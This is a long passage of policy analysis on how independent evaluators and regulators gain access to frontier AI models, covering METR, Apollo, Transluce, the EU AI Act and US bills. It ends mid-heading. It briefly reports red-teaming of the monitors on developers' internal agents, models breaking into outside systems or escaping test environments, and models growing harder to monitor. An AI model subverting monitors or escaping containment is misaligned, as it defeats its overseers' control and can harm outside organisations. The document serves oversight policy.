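Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check on it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the independence rules for accountants. He also says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

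The last objection is the strongest. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors fails here because supervisors get their power from the law and a bank can't dismiss them. The objection about social ties is harder to judge. Few people know how tests of frontier models go wrong, and many of them have worked together or live in the same city. Excluding everyone with friends at a developer might leave evaluators who are easier to mislead. METR questioned whether Anthropic had crossed its own warning threshold, which suggests some independence, though it agreed with the company that the risks were low.

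METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which should make it less dependent on fees from any developer. But it still relies on developers for access, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given it free use of their models. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI is covering the computing costs and providing equipment.

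OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer down. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, since expert help can be useful even when it isn't independent. But Goodfire's findings should carry less weight as a public check than those of an evaluator with no commercial interest in pleasing OpenAI.

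### Why access is not enough

Even when a developer gives an independent evaluator generous access, the results may not be useful, a problem that Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states in its title. An evaluator can read thousands of transcripts and interview dozens of engineers and still be unable to estimate how likely a model is to cause serious harm.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is premature to talk about "auditing" the risk that humans lose control of AI. An auditor checks a definite claim against an accepted standard, but developers don't usually make standardised claims about this risk that an outsider could prove false, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught their models to do well on those tests.

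METR's work at Anthropic supports her view. METR saw far more than the public did, but much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about it. Removing every redaction would have let more experts examine the evidence, but would not have settled how to interpret it.

One partial answer is to agree on which claim to test before the work begins. The claim "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use" is useful because a single clear case would disprove it. The evaluator could then specify which records it needs, how it will search them, and how many cases it might miss. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Tests inside a developer are hard to repeat because the next team may not get the same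 model or records. If Apollo's scope is as narrow as Meinke described, the evaluators now have good claims but lack the records needed to test them.

### Government institutes

Government institutes also rely largely on agreements, although American legislators have proposed making some access mandatory. By May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had testing agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first in August 2024, when the centre was called the US AI Safety Institute. A developer can decline to sign or stop cooperating without breaking a law.

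A government institute has some advantages over a non-profit. It can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, and it doesn't need a developer's goodwill to keep operating. But it answers to a government with its own interests, as the dispute over Britain's AI Security Institute showed in September 2026.

*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the British institute, which suggests a deliberate choice. The institute lost the chance to find a problem while Anthropic could still fix it or delay the launch.

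The White House's request that American officials see new OpenAI and Anthropic models first could have left the British institute with very little time to test them. If a developer allowed 30 days for testing before release and the American review took 25, the institute would have five. It could run existing tests but would struggle to investigate anything surprising.

Washington had reportedly dropped the request by mid-October. In *USA*, a written question and answer (Reed and Elmore, 2026), Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told Parliament on 3 December that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". White's letter the next day also mentioned Anthropic's continuing work with the institute. Pre-release testing therefore seems to have continued, but neither Elmore nor White specified in these statements which models the institute has received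 or whether it ever got Mythos 5.1.

A British law that required developers to submit their models would have dealt with Anthropic's decision, but it might have done less about the White House's request. An American company could have faced a legal duty in Britain while its own government pressed it to wait, and it would have had strong reasons to please Washington first.

### What consent has delivered, and how companies can take it back

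Voluntary access has already let outside evaluators find vulnerabilities that they could not have found with an ordinary account. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, with similar results. The public can't test these monitors because they track what a model does inside the company.

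For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose in the public report. A law might not have produced this access as quickly, given that the CREATES Act took more than three years to pass.

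But a developer can withdraw its consent without expelling anyone. It can withhold one model (as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1), interpret an agreed scope narrowly, reject a particular member of the evaluator's staff, or decline to renew a pilot. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the details. If OpenAI changed its mind, Transluce could apparently do little except say so publicly.

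Publicity puts some pressure on both companies, since they made their promises in public and have to answer for them. It works best when the evaluator could manage without another invitation, which a well-funded organisation like METR probably could and a smaller one might not. The pressure falls mainly on developers that have let someone in, because a developer that admits nobody gives evaluators no redactions or refused requests to report.

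## The European Union's rules on access for evaluators

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to demand access to a general-purpose AI model and fine a developer that refuses. Most leading Western developers have also signed a Code of Practice in which they promise to let independent evaluators test their riskiest models. Only the Commission can enforce these rules, so an evaluator that a developer turns away can complain but has no right of its own to access the model.

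### When the Commission can evaluate a model

Under *Article 92*, as published online by the European Commission, the Commission's AI Office can use the power for two purposes. It can check whether a developer is complying with the Act, but only if the information it has already requested under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models, particularly after a panel of independent scientists issues an alert. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

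If the office suspects that a developer has broken the rules, it must therefore request documents first, but it can go straight to testing if it suspects that a model is dangerous. In both cases it must consult a board of member-state representatives. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about the company's internal tests and safeguards. The request for access must then state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing.

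The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% figure is the higher one for developers with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission has to consider the length of an infringement when it sets the amount, but unlike the penalty in the CREATES Act, the maximum does not rise with each day of delay.

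Losing the European market might worry a frontier developer more than the fine. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. In urgent cases, it can temporarily keep a model off the market after a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act.

Amendments in 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). They did not change the evaluation power in Article 92. The Commission's online copy marks the amended passages, and none are in that article.

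### What access the Commission can demand

Article 92 itself mentions only APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, the Commission can ask for:

- the model's weights and source code;
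- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it; and
- "all levels of access granted to employees", or more.

This would be enough for white-box testing. It would also seem to allow experiments like the one on o3, in which researchers edited the model's reasoning midway.

The regulation also addresses some of evaluators' more mundane complaints. The Commission can set a minimum speed and volume for its requests, and the developer must not impose technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the test questions stay secret.

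The access must suit the aims of the evaluation, so a developer could object that a test of ordinary refusals does not require the weights. The regulation sets no standard deadline. The Commission chooses one for each request and can extend it if the developer gives good reasons. Article 92 does not mention interviews with staff.

### Who can test on the Commission's behalf

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate models. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement, or directly from its scientific panel. The panel has 60 members, according to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), and most of them work in academia, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

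A developer can comment on an expert's independence or qualifications but can't veto the appointment. The Commission can dismiss the expert over these comments only if they "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the legal criteria. This gives the evaluator a much stronger position than at OpenAI, which must approve each Transluce employee who takes part in its pilot.

The independence test may count against the most experienced evaluators. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with any AI provider, or has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have agreements with at least one developer. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude them, but if the Commission applied the test strictly, it would lose many of the people who know how these evaluations go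 wrong.

The experts also work for the Commission rather than the public. They must keep the developer's secrets, and the regulation gives them no right to publish what they find. An expert with full access to the weights could therefore tell outsiders less than METR did after its work at Anthropic.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission does not appear to have demanded access to a model under Article 92 by early December 2026, though it has asked developers for information. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, "external evaluation" and the monitoring of how people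 use models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly found them insufficient. A Commission spokesperson said each company had answered two requests by 25 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026). The second request covered how many incidents there had been, how many had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

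In December the Commission was reportedly preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson said that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not found that either company broke the law. It can test a model without first opening proceedings, and an open letter from three civil society groups has urged EU leaders to ensure that evaluations follow the requests for information.

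The dispute over these incidents may determine how far the power to demand access extends. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, argues that the Act plainly doesn't apply to such activities. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act can apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, and that Hugging Face has European customers.

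No court has decided whether the Commission could demand access to a model that a company uses only internally. A recital of the Act suggests that purely internal use may fall outside the rules if it isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A developer might argue that its most advanced research model meets both conditions. The Commission could respond that a model is essential to a commercial product if it writes the product's code or monitors other models.

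Staffing is another constraint. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Outside experts can make up some of the shortfall, but the office still has to choose them, define their task and judge their results.

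Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026), and the AI Office has asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations. Martino Lena argues that access is necessary but not enough, because developers still largely decide what "safe" means and when they have tested a model enough. She wants them to disclose those decisions in a standard form.

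### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but its articles don't require outside participation. That requirement comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

A developer that signs the chapter agrees to have qualified independent external evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. The developer chooses the evaluators, who need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, and suitable security. If the Code had applied to Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the company could have met this duty with another qualified evaluator and still declined to send the model to Britain's AI Security Institute.

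A developer doesn't need an external evaluator in two cases. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full assessment. This saves effort on minor updates, but the developer makes the initial comparison itself. The second is when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

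The Code requires "adequate" access, information, time and resources but doesn't set one standard for every test. Adequate access can include raw outputs, activations, the chain of thought and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Developers can consider the security risk when deciding what to provide. The Code is more specific about time, setting a norm of at least 20 business days.

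Charnock and colleagues point out a drawback of longer tests, which is that the developer may change the model considerably during those four weeks. The evaluators may then have tested a different version from the one it releases. A developer could reduce this problem by letting them repeat the most important tests on the final version.

### Free access and protection from retaliation

In a separate part of the chapter, signatories promise to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to models already on the market, again with an exception for similarly safe or safer models. The access covers the most capable released version, its chain of thought if there is one, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers must publish their criteria for selecting applicants.

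The EU's rules come closer to giving any qualified requester a right to access than anything Anthropic or OpenAI has offered by agreement. A university team that meets the published criteria can cite them if the developer rejects it. But the developer writes the criteria and decides how many evaluators are enough, and the team can't sue for access.

Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for their tests or for publishing what they find. Technical retaliation would include closing an account. The promise covers only evaluators who do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat, and who follow the developer's procedure for reporting vulnerabilities. That procedure normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings.

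The Code provides a safe harbour with a clear limit on delay, which the American pilots lack. Its main weakness is its narrow reach. It seems to protect only evaluators admitted under the Code, so a researcher who tests Claude or ChatGPT through an ordinary account may not qualify. It also can't bind prosecutors or other companies.

### Who signed, and what signing changes

By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the Code. xAI, now SpaceXSI, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the first list of signatories.

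The Act applies to developers whether or not they sign the Code, so the Commission can demand access under Article 92 from Meta as well as from Anthropic. Signatories can rely on the Code to prove that they comply, while other developers must show in another way that they meet the same legal duties. The Commission has said that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because it will know less about how they work. It can also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

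This leaves developers some room to avoid outside evaluators altogether. Meta could argue that thorough internal testing satisfies the Act, since a recital mentions "internal or independent external testing". The Commission might reply that the Act requires evaluations to reflect the state of the art, which now includes independent tests. A signatory that broke its promise would be in a weaker position than Meta, but because the Code is voluntary, the Commission would still have to show that the signatory had infringed the Act itself.

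### A proposal to define "appropriate" access

Under the Code, "appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. The Code doesn't specify which kinds of access belong to each of these very different standards. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed matching the standards to their own three levels of access.

| Level | Standard in the Code | Access to the model | Information about the developer's own tests | When it might suit |
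|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Best practice | Black-box | General statements about the results | A minor update or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | State of the art | Grey-box | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | More innovative | White-box | Full reports and transcripts | A step-change in ability, or a release that depends on the evaluation |

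The proposal would make disputes easier to settle. Suppose an evaluator asks for log-probabilities on a model that is much better at finding software vulnerabilities than its predecessor, and the developer offers only an ordinary API. Under the Code's wording, the two could argue until the release date about what access is appropriate. Under the proposed levels, the improvement would indicate AL2, which includes log-probabilities.

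But someone still has to decide whether a jump is "significant" or a "step-change", and that decision would determine whether evaluators could change a model's internal states or only observe some of them. The paper presents the match with the Code as a belief, which the Commission has not adopted, and predicts that the standards will shift over time. Developers might also treat AL1 as sufficient in most cases because it is labelled best practice. The AI Office could prevent this by publishing examples of releases that need each level.

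The levels describe what an evaluator can see, not how much confidence its conclusions deserve. Brundage and colleagues proposed a separate scale for that confidence in the same month. Its lowest level matches the best current practice, and its two highest are not yet feasible. An evaluator with white-box access could still rank low on that scale if it had to take the company's word for how it uses the model internally.

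### Whether a rival developer could qualify

A rival has essentially no chance of gaining access under Article 92. The Commission must assess an expert's independence from *any* provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. OpenAI's staff could hardly qualify as independent experts to evaluate Anthropic's models, even though OpenAI has no stake in Anthropic, because OpenAI is itself a provider.

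The implementing regulation also protects developers' secrets from rivals during an investigation. If the Commission used Anthropic's confidential documents in a case against OpenAI, it could show the unredacted documents to OpenAI's outside lawyers and technical experts, but not to OpenAI's employees. An outside expert who joined OpenAI or another competitor within three years of the investigation would have to report the move and confirm that they no longer had the documents. American legislators or companies could adopt a similar arrangement for evaluators who handle several developers' secrets.

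The Code is less strict, because its test of independence is mainly whether the evaluator depends on the developer under test. Anthropic neither funds nor directs OpenAI's safety researchers, so it could arguably appoint them, though it would not have to. A repeat of the 2025 exchange might then count towards both companies' duties. The AI Office might object that a competitor has its own reasons to exaggerate or hide a finding. It has held a workshop on the independence of external evaluators, so it may yet define independence more tightly.

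### Refused access in EU competition law

A rival that can't qualify as an evaluator might turn to competition law. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a company to abuse a dominant position. The basic case on refusals is *Bronner* (1998). The publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a nationwide home-delivery network that belonged to a much larger publisher. The EU's Court of Justice said that a refusal would be an abuse only if:

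1. it was likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for access;
2. it had no objective justification; and
3. the service was indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute.

The newspaper failed the test because it could reach readers by post or through shops, and nothing made it impossible to build a second delivery network. It wasn't enough that a second network would be too expensive for a paper with a small circulation. OpenAI would fail the same test against Anthropic because it launched GPT-5 without its ordinary access to Claude.

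The Court relaxed the rule in February 2025, in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Google had refused to make the system work with an app from the energy company Enel X that helped drivers find and book charging points. The Italian competition authority fined Google about €102 million. The Court held that access does not have to be indispensable if the dominant company built its platform for others to use as well as itself. A refusal can be unlawful if it could harm competition and access would make the app more attractive to consumers. The company can still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or be technically impossible.

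This should help a rival that wants to use an AI developer's API, because the developer built the API for outside customers. The rival would not have to show that it had dealt with the developer before, or that the developer had sacrificed profit, as plaintiffs in American refusal-to-deal cases often must. Dominance under EU law also tends to require a lower market share than monopoly power does in American courts, and a share of 50% usually creates a presumption of dominance.

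Even so, OpenAI would probably have lost a European case over the 2025 cut-off. Customers had several alternatives to Claude, so Anthropic was unlikely to be dominant. Enel X needed Android Auto so that drivers could use its app in their cars. OpenAI wanted access to Claude to measure a competitor's product, and could still offer ChatGPT to everyone without it. Anthropic could also have defended the cut-off on security grounds by citing distillation, though a court would have asked whether a narrower restriction would have worked.

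EU law therefore gives a rival a better argument about the refusal itself, but the argument is useful only if one developer gets far ahead of the others. An independent evaluator, which sells no competing model, gains even less. The process is also slow. Enel X first asked Google for access in September 2018, and the Court ruled more than six years later.

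## American laws and bills on access for evaluators

No American law appears to let an independent evaluator or a rival demand access to a frontier model for safety testing. Some state laws require developers to hire an auditor or to explain how they use outside evaluators, and the White House has a voluntary agreement with six companies. Several stronger proposals are pending in Congress.

### What the state laws require

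California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that includes their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They don't have to give any particular evaluator access, and they could apparently comply by disclosing that no outside evaluators were involved.

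The law has more force once a developer has made a promise, because the developer must follow its own framework. If the framework says that outsiders will test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and the company releases one without that test, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The evaluator that the company failed to invite could not sue. The risk of a penalty gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

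New York's RAISE Act is similar in structure to SB 53. Both use revenue to separate large frontier developers from the rest, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring an annual audit. But the audit covers compliance with the developer's framework, and a developer can comply fully even if the framework is weak. If a framework commits the developer to three easy tests, an auditor may confirm that the developer ran them without asking whether they would have caught any problems.

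Massachusetts may become the first state to require outside tests of the models themselves. In July 2026, its Senate passed a provision under which independent evaluators would test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The provision is one section of an economic development bill, and the House version omits it (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since 30 July, and it will die if they don't agree by the end of the session on 5 January 2027.

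California may also add to SB 53 through the Assure Act, a new proposal that would place third-party auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 7 December 2026).

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed on 29 September 2026, now has deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

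The timing is awkward because the companies have only four weeks to find auditors and will hire them a month before the standards are due. Anthropic and OpenAI already host outside evaluators and may be able to build on those contracts, while a company without such contracts will probably turn to a large consulting firm. The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline breaks no law, but it might still want to avoid annoying an administration that reviews its models.

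### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. It had five original cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since put forward a revised version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that Obernolte had not formally joined it, but that the two were still talking.

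The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) provides for two forms of outside assessment. One is an annual audit of whether a developer follows its own framework. The other is a continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation, which the Commerce Department would license.

| | Annual audit | Continuing assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending in the past 36 months |
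| Who tests | A third party with proven competence | A licensed verification organisation |
| Who chooses the tester | The developer, which may pay but not according to the result | The developer, from among those with a licence |
| Access owed | The records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit | The same, unredacted and on request |
| Report | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days | At least every six months, to the regulator and the developer at the same time |
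| Could a rival qualify? | The text bars only those with a financial interest in the developer, or the reverse | No, because the organisation must be independent of the AI industry |

The bill gives assessors broad access, including to staff. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act does not mention staff, and Apollo Research can approach OpenAI's staff only under restrictions. The continuing assessment also covers models that a company uses only internally. But the bill doesn't list any technical tools. If an assessor asked to fine-tune a model or read its activations, the developer could dispute that this was "reasonably necessary".

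A developer that refuses access would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so the maximum penalty for one violation would be less than 2% of its revenue, though several refusals might count as several violations. Only the US attorney general and state attorneys general who have opted in could sue. If a developer resisted giving access, the verification organisation would have to describe the resulting limits in its report, which the regulator would receive without the developer editing it first.

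The bill gives the regulator stronger powers when the danger is immediate. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a verification organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, initially for up to 45 days, and fine a developer that disobeys up to $10 million a day. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

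Licensing also changes the assessor's incentives. A verification organisation can lose its licence if a developer it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended a sufficient fix. An assessor that was lenient to please a client would therefore risk its licence. The rule might also lead some assessors to write excessively long lists of recommendations to protect themselves.

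The bill is less clear about how much of the annual audit the government would see. One clause gives officials a redacted copy, while another makes the developer send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. Reading the bill to require the unredacted audit seems more sensible, since a regulator needs to see the redacted parts to judge whether the company was entitled to hide them.

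### Whether federal law would replace state law

A federal duty could reduce access overall if it displaced stronger state laws. Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act might have overridden all three state frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary, notes that the July bill narrowed the override to transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those areas matter most for evaluators, and the Massachusetts provision would probably have been invalid.

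By December, however, neither the revised FRONTIER Act nor the two main competing bills would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues report that, like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organisations for assessments.

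An approval requirement shifts the burden of delay onto the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that argues with its assessor for three months can keep selling the model while it pays any fines. If it needed a satisfactory assessment to win approval, those three months would cost it sales, so it would have a strong reason to supply whatever the assessor asked for, even if the assessor had no right to sue.

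The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators, rather than private ones, work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the bill on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the full text as forthcoming.

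This would stop developers from choosing their own evaluators, and a company would find it hard to exclude an official whom the law had put there. But an administration that wanted a model released quickly, or that was in a dispute with its developer, could pressure the evaluators, and outside researchers would see only what the government chose to publish. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, but point out that most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

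### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

In September 2025, before this autumn's bills, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill for compulsory government testing, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Developers would have to take part and hand over what the department needed, which could include code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not deploy its model and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

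The department would also have to use the results to write a plan for permanent oversight. The plan would analyse what the tests had found about dangers such as scheming, self-replication and use as a weapon, and recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. Testing before setting standards is reasonable when nobody yet knows what a good standard would be, but until then the public would depend on the department's judgement.

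| Proposal | Who tests | Main consequence of refusing | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Auditors and licensed organisations that the developer hires | Daily fines | Introduced in July; revised since by Trahan |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Probably no approval, and so no release | Announced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Civil penalties; the government can block a model | Discussion draft |
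| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | No deployment, and daily fines | Introduced in September 2025; not passed |

The bills' prospects are uncertain. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill. Two days after that report, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

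### The case for making outside assessment compulsory

A coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute argued for compulsion in a letter to Senate leaders dated 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The coalition said voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". It wanted mandatory, independent audits, and it wanted the government, not the companies, to set safety standards.

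The dispute between OpenAI and Apollo Research over the scope of Apollo's work supports the coalition's description. A legal requirement would also cover developers that have not invited any evaluators. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) welcomed the idea of independent monitors but said that legislation was needed to require them at all companies.

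The July FRONTIER Act would only partly solve the problem the coalition describes, because a developer could still replace a strict licensed organisation with a lenient one. Letting the regulator assign the assessor, or requiring the developer to explain a dismissal, would protect the assessor better.

### Whether compulsory review would favour incumbents

Opponents of mandatory review worry that it would protect the largest developers from competition. Some audit costs are about the same for companies of any size. If an audit costs $5 million a year, three years of audits would take 1.5% of the budget of a developer that spends $1 billion over that time, but 0.15% of the budget of one that spends $10 billion. A larger company's audit would probably cost more, so the gap would be smaller than this, but it would remain.

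The bill's supporters reply that it exempts small companies from the expensive duties. One, quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, said that tying coverage to large investments would let smaller innovators build technology "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape". That is a good answer for a start-up with a $20 million budget, but less so for a challenger that has just crossed the $10 billion line and would have 90 days to hire a verification organisation. If its established competitors had already signed up the few good ones, it might have to hire a poor one or break the law.

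This concern is stronger for pre-release approval. A company with several successful products can keep earning while it waits two months for a decision, but a newcomer with one model may run out of money. Incumbents could also influence what counts as adequate, since the FRONTIER Act directs developers to follow widely accepted industry practices, many of which the incumbents wrote.

The objection seems weak against an audit duty limited to companies that spend billions, and much stronger against a licence for every advanced model. Exempting smaller companies also reduces safety. Under the July text, the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If better methods let a small company build a dangerous model for $200 million, the developer would have to report on the model but would not need an outside audit.

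### Too few evaluators, and the risk of leaks

A law that requires developers to hire assessors does not ensure that anyone knows how to do the assessments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised this problem with OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework. It argued that the most important requirements, including third-party audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist and would have to be developed first.

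Cotra's doubts about "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI also apply to the FRONTIER Act, which asks assessors to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. An assessor could say with some confidence that a company's monitoring had missed a particular attack, but a judgment about overall benefits and risks would be mostly opinion.

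The bill allows for a shortage of licensed organisations at the start. The duty begins one year after the department first licenses an organisation "with capacity to accept an engagement". If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, and the department took the full 180 days to write its rules and granted a licence the day it finished, the duty would begin at the end of June 2028. But licensing one organisation with room for one client would be enough to start the one-year period for every very large developer. The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office to report each year on the market for these organisations and their independence.

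Officials may find it hard to agree on which evaluators are independent. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. An official who shared that view could deny licences to several of the most experienced groups, and one who cared more about commercial ties might reject the consulting firms. Lawmakers are still learning about evaluators' work and its pitfalls, as News From The States (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*.

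To address developers' fear of leaks, the FRONTIER Act also lets them restrict what auditors copy or take away and require auditors to work on their premises. These precautions make sense for weights or a training method. Restrictions on note-taking are more doubtful, since an auditor who can't keep a record of a troubling transcript will find it hard to defend a finding that the company disputes.

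### Why a competitor could not sue for access

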